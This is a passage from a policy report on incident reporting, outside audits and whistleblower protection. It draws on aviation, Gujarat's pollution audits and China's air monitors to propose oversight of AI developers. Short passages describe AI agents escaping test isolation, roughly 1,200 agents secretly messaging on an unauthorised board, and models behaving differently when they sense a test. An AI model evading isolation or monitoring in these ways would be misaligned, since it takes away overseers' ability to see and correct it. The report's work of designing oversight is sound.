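The increase shows the authorities heard about more events, but not that each report was accurate. A controller could report promptly and still leave out an embarrassing instruction. Naviair's investigators can check for such omissions because they compare reports of separation losses with radar and voice recordings and interview the controllers. Searching the radar recordings for unreported losses would also give a better estimate of how many events go unreported.

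The Danish case also does not show how much of the increase came from immunity, because other changes could have contributed. The same reform introduced a duty to report and fines for failing to do so, and Naviair added electronic forms, briefings and feedback for reporters.

Evidence from the Netherlands suggests more directly that fear reduces reporting. In 2000, the authorities prosecuted three controllers over a 1998 incident in which an aircraft or vehicle was wrongly on a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. The Dutch air traffic agency said controllers' incident reports then halved, according to FlightGlobal. If the number of incidents did not change, fear suppressed about half the reports controllers would otherwise have made. However, the agency had an interest in opposing such prosecutions, and a European official said other countries had not seen a similar fall.

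### The European rule

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, extended a version of the Danish approach across the EU. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other listed staff must report certain events that could pose a significant risk to safety, including near misses. They normally report to their employer, which must then report the events to the national authority. Employers and national authorities must also accept voluntary reports of other hazards.

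Employers cannot punish staff for what they report, and authorities generally cannot bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only from a report. The protection also covers other people named in the report, so a co-pilot can report honestly without being disloyal to a colleague. National criminal law can still apply.

| | United States (ASRS) | Denmark (2001 law) | EU Regulation 376/2014 |
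|---|---|---|---|
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes for listed events |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 72 hours, to qualify for immunity | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the organisation |
| Protection | No FAA fine or suspension, but the finding stands | No prosecution or discipline | No punishment by the employer, and limits on official proceedings |
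| Main exclusions | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse | Wilful misconduct, serious disregard of an obvious risk |

The regulation also requires organisations to analyse the events they report. If they find a safety risk, they generally have 30 days to send the authority preliminary results and up to three months to send final results. An organisation can therefore warn the authority before knowing the cause.

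### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Aviation's protections did not prevent one of the industry's worst disclosure failures, which involved Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push its nose down without any action by the pilot. Boeing designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds, such as those soon after take-off.

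In November 2016, two Boeing technical pilots learned of this extension but did not tell the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group believed that MCAS operated only in rare conditions, so it left MCAS out of its training report, and airlines' manuals and courses omitted the system too. MCAS later contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people.

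Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice that the two employees had deceived the group. Prosecutors charged only one of them, whom a jury later acquitted. Boeing also admitted that other employees had told a different part of the FAA, which assessed the aircraft's airworthiness, about the extension. The officials responsible for training lacked information that others at the FAA had.

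Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid more demanding training, because airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions. According to a congressional investigation, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator sessions. On an order of 200 aircraft, that would come to $200 million.

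The FAA already offered leniency to companies. Its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers companies that hold approvals to design or build aircraft. Under the programme, a company that promptly reports a violation and fixes it receives a letter of correction instead of a fine. The guidance dates from October 2016, a month before the technical pilots learned about the extension.

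This programme probably could not have changed the outcome. It covers rule violations, and the technical pilots may not have considered an outdated briefing a violation. More importantly, a letter of correction lets a company avoid a fine, but Boeing would still have faced the $200 million discount and the possible loss of sales to a competitor.

ASRS would not have helped much either. It accepts reports from anyone, but its main benefit is protection from the FAA. An employee who reveals costly information about a new aircraft has more to fear from the employer. The ASRS waiver also covers only inadvertent violations, so it would not protect someone who had knowingly withheld information.

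The protections that work for a pilot's honest mistake carry over poorly to a company's commercial secret. Authorities can remove the threatened penalty, which is most of what a pilot risks by reporting, but they cannot protect a company from its customers' reactions, which are most of what it risks.

### Borrowing the model for AI

Many proposals for AI incident reporting cite ASRS. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by an agency other than the regulator, but doubt that it would suit AI.

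In these industries, a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because learning requires candour and people are less candid when they might be fined. Regulators usually handle compulsory reports of serious harm, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the systems for learning. These agencies may earn more trust, and they have less reason to discourage reports that could make a regulator look ineffective.

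Near misses are a good reason to have a learning system. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed a similar pattern, a law that covered only major harm would miss more than 99% of them.

The American railways show that copying the design of ASRS is not enough. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for them, which it presents as evidence of ASRS's influence. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. The railways had the same independent operator as aviation but less support from companies.

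AI developers may be equally reluctant. Wei and Heim point out that developers compete intensely and have been unwilling to share technical information. They also note that the AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. AI incidents also happen in many industries, so a single group of specialists would struggle to analyse them all.

An AI engineer who reports a problem mainly risks losing her job. She has no government licence to suspend, so a waiver like the FAA's would give her little protection. Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots, so NASA can conceal who filed a report by deleting a name and an airport. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and an account of an agent escaping from a test could identify both the company and the team.

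Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that compulsory reporting can influence companies even when voluntary reporting does not. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had stolen the key too. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These figures measure harm to consumers rather than the accuracy of the reports, but they suggest that companies respond to clear duties.

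Several proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for less serious harm. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* would add reports from the public, which could reveal incidents that a company did not notice or chose not to disclose.

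In January 2025, an Indian government subcommittee advised that a national database of AI incidents should not begin as an enforcement tool or aim to penalise those who report. Government guidelines published that November also called for a national database, but they are policy rather than law. Separating the database from penalties protects a company only if other agencies cannot use its report as evidence. American rules explicitly restrict the FAA's use of ASRS reports, and an Indian company would probably want a similar guarantee before describing its own failures.

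### Whether immunity excuses negligence

Protecting people who report may also protect people who were careless. An air traffic controller who can avoid punishment by filing a report has less reason to concentrate. GAIN Working Group E quotes the American Law Institute's argument that punishing negligence gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting".

The group also quotes the opposing argument that negligent people may be impossible to deter because they do not notice the risk. A reckless person knows about the risk and takes it anyway. Aviation's exclusions broadly follow this distinction, removing protection for deliberate violations and gross negligence but not for most honest mistakes.

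In difficult cases, investigators can use a "substitution test", in which they consider whether a colleague with similar training and experience would probably have done the same in the circumstances. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent the next mistake, and the employer should look for the cause in the training or equipment. A controller who reports an error can still face retraining or lose the right to work in a position, provided the purpose is safety rather than punishment.

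Such exclusions leave reporters somewhat unsure whether they are protected, because someone else decides afterwards whether a mistake was gross negligence, so a controller who made a serious error might stay silent. But protecting every kind of conduct would let a controller who worked while drunk escape punishment by reporting it, and few people would accept that.

The other safeguard is keeping enforcement separate from reporting. The FAA cannot normally use a pilot's ASRS report against them, but it can investigate the same flight using radar, recordings and witnesses. Australia's parliamentary committee proposed the same separation for AI companies.

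Barring a regulator from using a company's report works less well when the company holds all the evidence. If an AI agent's misconduct appears only in its developer's logs, a regulator that cannot use the developer's report may have no way to begin its own investigation. An AI law could protect the report itself but still let the regulator demand the underlying logs, much as Schwarcz and colleagues propose for cyberattacks.

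The argument that negligence cannot be deterred is also weaker for companies. A controller's attention may lapse without any decision on his part, but a company chooses how much to spend on monitoring and how many safeguards to switch off during a test, and a penalty can influence those choices. An AI law could therefore generously protect an engineer who reports a mistake, and give her employer a smaller reduction in penalties that depends on disclosing promptly, monitoring adequately and fixing the problem.

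## Field tests of auditors and automatic monitors

A regulator can require an outside audit to check whether a company monitors itself properly, but an auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to report good news. Two pollution studies measured how much such pressures distort reports and what happened when the arrangements changed. In India, researchers changed how factories got their auditors. In China, the government connected air-quality monitors to a central network, so city officials could no longer edit the readings before sending them.

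In both countries, researchers had a second measurement to compare with the reports, so they could estimate how many were wrong. Danish aviation authorities and American car regulators could only count the reports they received.

### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's High Court introduced outside audits in 1996 because inspections seemed to be failing. Every plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm each year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the board.

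The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose the certificate, and a plant that filed no report risked closure.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency brought in more work. The board's officials did not trust the reports and gave most of them only a formal review.

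### The experiment

The study covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009, the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised. The fee covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
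- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks, and arrived unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

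Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants that were under the ordinary system. Auditors did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay or reach the board.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne dust, but the repeat measurements put 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat measurements placed only 19% there. If plants had been controlling their emissions to stay just within the law, the repeat measurements would have shown the same cluster. The auditors were evidently making up figures that were low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious.

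The table combines all the air and water pollutants and uses approximate figures.

| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

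In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The same firms' honesty depended heavily on the terms of the job, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

### What the plants did next

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that Duflo and her co-authors belong to, gives the reduction as 28%.

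Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

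The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the ordinary system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the high readings were genuine, because those plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

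### Which parts of the package mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test every part separately.

They also expected each part to depend on the others. If auditors earn a fixed fee but plants still choose them, a lenient auditor still gets more work. If an official assigns the auditor but nobody checks the readings, the auditor can keep the fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe. Repeat measurements alone would leave auditors relying on the plants for their next job.

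The bonus for accuracy began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Ordinary plants had no similar jump. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers did not randomly choose who received it, and something else might have changed at the same time.

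After an audit firm had seen the colleges repeat the measurements at a client audited under the ordinary system, its later reports on plants in that system became more accurate. Firms seem to have realised that somebody might check their work there too.

The accuracy figures also leave out plants that filed no report, about 30% of each group in a typical year. Adjusting for the missing plants' characteristics changed the main results only slightly. The results might have been weaker in a longer trial, since college staff could eventually start colluding with the auditors they checked. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but the benefit estimate depends mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm from pollution.

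The board approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. The approved design included random allocation, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor audit firms can choose who audits a plant. The 80% improvement comes from the trial, in which all the parts operated together, so a government that used random assignment without the rechecks would have no good reason to expect the same result.

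### China's automatic monitors

China changed who could alter its air pollution measurements. City officials used to collect readings of PM10, airborne particles small enough to inhale, and send them to the central government, which judged the officials partly on air quality. Nobody checked the figures before they arrived, so officials could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number.

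Under the new system, each station sent its readings to the central government in real time, and the public could see them every hour. Software compared nearby stations and raised an alert if their readings were inconsistent. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so new equipment could not explain a change in the figures.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) covers 654 stations in 123 cities that had data from before and after the switch to automatic monitoring. The first group of cities had to switch by 1 January 2013 and the second by 1 January 2014, though some switched earlier.

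Connecting a city's monitors does not make its air dirtier, so if reported pollution jumps that day, the earlier figures were probably too low. The comparison is more reliable because cities connected on different dates. If they had all connected at once, a single spell of smog could have caused the jump everywhere. The different dates also allow connected cities to be compared with those not yet connected.

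Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the change. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor weather conditions showed a jump, according to the study's working paper (2019).

Officials might have chosen a convenient date, such as the start of a cleaner season, to hide earlier cheating. The researchers therefore looked separately at 84 cities that made the switch on the official deadline, where the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms. Reported pollution also stayed higher over the following year, so the jump was not just a brief disturbance during installation.

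The figures for other pollutants suggest that officials understated PM10 deliberately, since careless record-keeping would probably have affected those figures too. PM10 determined the official air-pollution score more than 90% of the time, so officials had the most to gain from understating it. When the monitors went online, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

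Not every city had understated its pollution. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that more than 70% of the estimates for individual cities were positive, and 33 were statistically significant. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to understate more.

This method can detect only manipulation that stopped when the monitors went online, because manipulation that worked equally well before and after would not make the readings jump. It also can't separate the effects of real-time transmission, comparisons between stations and public display, because cities received them together. The researchers checked whether stricter rules on missing data could have produced the jump and found that they could not.

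### Cotton in the air intake

Officials who could no longer alter the reported readings could still tamper with the air reaching the monitor. In March 2016, the head of a district environmental bureau in Xi'an told staff to sneak into monitoring stations and stuff cotton gauze into the sampling equipment. Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reported that he said he was under "immense pressure" because his performance reviews depended on the readings. The equipment belonged to an automated station that published its data in real time, according to a case summary from InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

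Other cities used different methods. Caixin Global's *What Bad Air?* (2018) reported that the Shaoyang city government, in Hunan province, sent two trucks to spray water vapour near monitoring stations during smog. In Linfen, in Shanxi province, people interfered with six stations nearly 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. Courts convicted 16 people, according to SHINE's *Shanxi city clears the air over pollution*.

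These cases do not show how common tampering was, since successful tampering may have gone unnoticed. But tampering with a station was harder than editing a spreadsheet, because somebody had to enter the station or park a truck outside it, and risked being seen and leaving physical evidence.

An AI developer could do something similar even if its logs went straight to a regulator, for instance by running its riskiest agents on computers outside the logging system. Carmakers' telemetry has the same gap when its designers leave out signs of a crash. A regulator would need to check that the logs cover all the developer's computers and that nobody has edited them.

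### Five arrangements for AI developers

AI audits are at an earlier stage. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, and California's Assembly Bill 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. That month, Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported.

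METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks, have published investigations of the July attack on Hugging Face. In its August report, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

These arrangements do different jobs, and the pollution studies suggest a different question to ask first about each.

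| Arrangement | What it can give an overseer | First question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audits in Illinois | A regular outside check that the law requires | Does the developer choose and pay the auditor? |
| California's register | A list of people and firms who do audits | Does anyone repeat part of their work? |
| External auditor under the White House accord | An outside check at six large companies | Who outside the company receives bad findings? |
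| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | A closer view of daily work | Can the company remove an evaluator or edit a report? |
| METR's and Redwood's investigations | A detailed account of one known incident | Who decided which records the investigators saw? |

### Who chooses and pays

In every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. Illinois's audits will work the same way unless someone other than the company assigns the auditor. A voluntary accord or pledge is weaker still, because a company unhappy with one evaluator can look for another or withdraw.

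A register of auditors would not stop false reporting on its own. Gujarat already certified its auditors and could decertify those who lied, but they were unlikely to be caught, and 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. A register could still help a state assign auditors at random, since officials need a list of qualified candidates to draw from.

Developers could still pay for audits without choosing their auditors. Each could pay a fee into a pool, and the state would use the pool to pay every auditor the same rate. The fee would have to cover a thorough audit, or auditors would have a reason to cut corners, as they did in Gujarat.

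Insurers may also demand honest audits. An insurer that covers damage from an AI agent wants to know the real risk, so it has less reason than the developer to prefer a lenient auditor. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for insurers, recommend accrediting outside auditors and using their reports to decide whom to insure. But insurers may not yet know enough to demand good audits. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature controls on autonomous agents.

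### What the auditor sees and publishes

In Gujarat, auditors could take their own samples from a plant's chimney or wastewater pipe, whereas AI auditors mostly depend on records that the developer creates and stores. METR and Redwood had no legal power to demand OpenAI's records, so they could examine only what the company agreed to share and any evidence from Hugging Face or the public.

That access was still valuable, because nobody outside OpenAI could have counted the agents' messages from public traces alone. But the investigators were studying an attack that the victim had already announced. An overseer can learn a good deal from their work about that incident, and very little about incidents that OpenAI never found or disclosed.

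Embedded evaluators might do better if they could choose which systems to examine and search the logs themselves. The access that Australia's parliamentary committee proposed would allow this, but it could also make evaluators less independent, since people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, though each replacement would have to learn the company's systems.

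Auditors' right to publish matters as much as their access. Lawyers for hacked companies, for example, sometimes softened investigators' reports or prevented them. An AI developer may have good reasons to remove a password from a report or delay the details of an unfixed flaw, but it shouldn't be able to change the conclusions.

One solution is for the auditor to send the full report to the regulator and the company at the same time, as Gujarat's auditors did, and let the company request cuts only from the public version. The auditor could then state how many passages the company asked to remove and why. An investigator without a regulator's backing, such as METR, could agree on these terms before starting work. Otherwise, it might soften a report so that the company invites it back.

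### Who checks the auditor

In Gujarat, the college staff could repeat a measurement only some days later, when the pollution might have changed. AI auditors can avoid this problem if the developer keeps an agent's log, because a second auditor can then read the same record. A regulator could send a random 20% of the transcripts to another auditor, who would judge them without seeing the first auditor's conclusions.

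But if the developer deletes the worst runs before either auditor arrives, the two auditors will agree and both be wrong. To prevent this, the developer's computers, like the Chinese stations, would need to send a copy of each record outside the developer's control as soon as they created it.

A regulator could also test an auditor by planting incidents. Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by Rahman (2012), in which a supervisor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. If a regulator hid 20 artificial break-ins in a developer's logs and the auditor found 15, the auditor would probably catch about three-quarters of break-ins of that kind. This estimate would be more useful than knowing whether the auditor holds a certificate, but it would be too high if the artificial break-ins were easier to spot than real ones.

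### What does not carry over from smoke

Gujarat had a numerical limit for dust, and two competent people using the same instrument should get similar readings. AI evaluators have no comparable instrument for deciding whether an agent deceived its developer or was confused. Bommasani and colleagues cite the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" as one sign that the field is immature.

An accuracy bonus based on whether an auditor agrees with a second auditor about an agent's motives is risky, because both might learn to give the conventional answer and ignore unusual evidence. A regulator could still pay for accuracy on facts that people can check, such as how many runs a monitor covered or whether an agent used somebody else's password.

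Serious misbehaviour by AI agents is also much rarer than factory pollution. A plant's chimney emits something whenever the plant is working, so even one day's sample gives some information about its pollution. If one agent run in a million includes a break-in, an auditor who reads 10,000 randomly chosen runs has only about a 1% chance of seeing one. Auditors of AI agents therefore need automated searches and tests that put agents in tempting situations, and somebody has to check the quality of those searches and tests too.

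Gujarat's plants also knew when their auditors would come and could run cleaner that day, which is one reason the repeat visits were unannounced. An AI developer could similarly switch on extra safeguards for an audit. An unannounced visit to the company would not be enough, because the model itself may also behave differently if it treats the situation as a test.

Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three organisations can evaluate the most capable models and one is lenient, a developer has a one-in-three chance of being assigned the lenient one. An auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complicated businesses. Longer assignments would save time, but any assignment to a lenient auditor would also last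 longer.

Finally, the dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because an accurate report could lead the board to cut off their electricity. An auditor under the White House accord could be just as accurate, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored the findings would have much less to lose.

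## Staff who report past their employer

An auditor or an agency can miss an incident because it doesn't know which records to ask for. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his complaint describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

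Bonta blamed the attack on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Employees are the obvious witnesses to that culture. If one of them told Bonta's office that a team had seen agents misbehaving in late May, the office would know whom to question and which weeks of logs to demand. The employee wouldn't need to supply proof, because the logs could provide it.

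### Why staff stay silent

An engineer who reports a danger outside her company may lose her job, her shares and her standing with the few other companies that need her skills. If she has $2 million in shares and reporting carries a 10% chance of losing them, it costs her $200,000 on average. She usually loses nothing by staying silent, since any fine falls on her employer. She will report only if she cares enough about the danger or somebody rewards her.

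An overseer needs only one person to report an incident, so it should help when many people know about it. If 20 employees know and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But if the company fires a critic and the chance for each of the 20 drops to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%.

Even these figures assume each person decides independently. People in the same company tend to fear the same managers, and each may assume somebody else has already reported the problem. At Cruise, more than 100 employees knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian, yet California's DMV learned of it from another government agency.

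### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity (shares he had already earned) at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

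In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

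The signatories asked companies to commit voluntarily to protecting staff who spoke up. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, objected that nobody could enforce such commitments without a law. California has since passed one, and federal lawmakers have proposed another.

These changes make it harder for a company to buy silence with a contract, but it can still fire an employee and dispute the reason. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody outside the company can establish whether the firing was retaliation, and her former colleagues may draw their own conclusions.

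### What California protects

SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by ignoring its own safety framework.

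The danger test is easier to meet than the test for a critical safety incident, because the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists but doesn't have to wait for harm to occur. The harm she fears must still reach SB 53's threshold for catastrophe, mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise. That threshold doesn't apply to reports that the company has broken the transparency rules, so an employee who can point to a broken rule has an easier route.

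An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list omits journalists and Cal OES, the office that receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who wrote only to Cal OES might therefore have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel. Under the California Legislature's text, the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the disclosures quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This could get a warning past an obstructive manager. But anonymity gives little protection if only four people had seen the evidence, and the directors may do nothing. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, The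 New York Times reported that month that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing so that releases would stay on schedule.

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This division matters because the company usually holds the emails that would reveal its motive. A judge can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff into silence.

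### Europe and the federal bill

The EU AI Office launched a reporting tool in November 2025. It lets people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models stay anonymous both when they report violations of the AI Act and when they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

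Users of the EU's whistleblower tool for the AI Act had to rely on confidentiality alone for its first eight months. The Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation, has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if the company had broken no law. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026).

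The bill has made little progress. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in early December. If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

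| | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees with responsibility for critical safety risks | People who learn of a violation through their work, including contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger |
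| Outside recipients | Attorney general or a federal authority | AI Office | Congress and federal authorities |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Protection from retaliation since 2 August | Not law |

### Who is left out

Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects. An engineer who builds training software may be the first to notice that agents can reach the internet, but the law does not cover her if managing safety risks is someone else's job. California's older whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a suspected legal violation, including a breach of SB 53, but it would not clearly protect a warning about something dangerous but legal.

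SB 53's special protections also leave out contractors, a serious gap because outside firms do some of the riskiest work. For example, an outside partner built the hacking exercises that left Anthropic's models connected to the real internet. A worker at that firm who noticed the mistake would not have been one of Anthropic's covered employees.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors but may not help staff in California. According to AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, the directive protects people from retaliation if their contracts fall under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office an anonymous tip, but might have no European remedy if her employer identified and fired her.

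New York is trying to attract reports before its AI law takes effect. On 17 September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James asked workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct by AI companies (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office offers a confidential portal. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception.

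### The cases of 2026

As of early December, there is no publicly known case from 2026 in which a regulator first learned of an incident from a confidential report by an AI company employee. This is weak evidence that none exists, because agencies keep such reports secret. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports his office reviews, which should give the first count.

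The disputes that became public began with warnings inside companies. In June, the engineer Devin Kim sued Elon Musk's xAI, alleging that co-founder Jimmy Ba had fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to leaders on safety. Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented measurements of a model to avoid testing that EU rules required, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. If that is true, the AI Office would have wanted to know at the time, but its reporting tool did not yet exist. The public heard the allegation about nine months after Kim lost his job. xAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit.

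Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but OpenAI gave no details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

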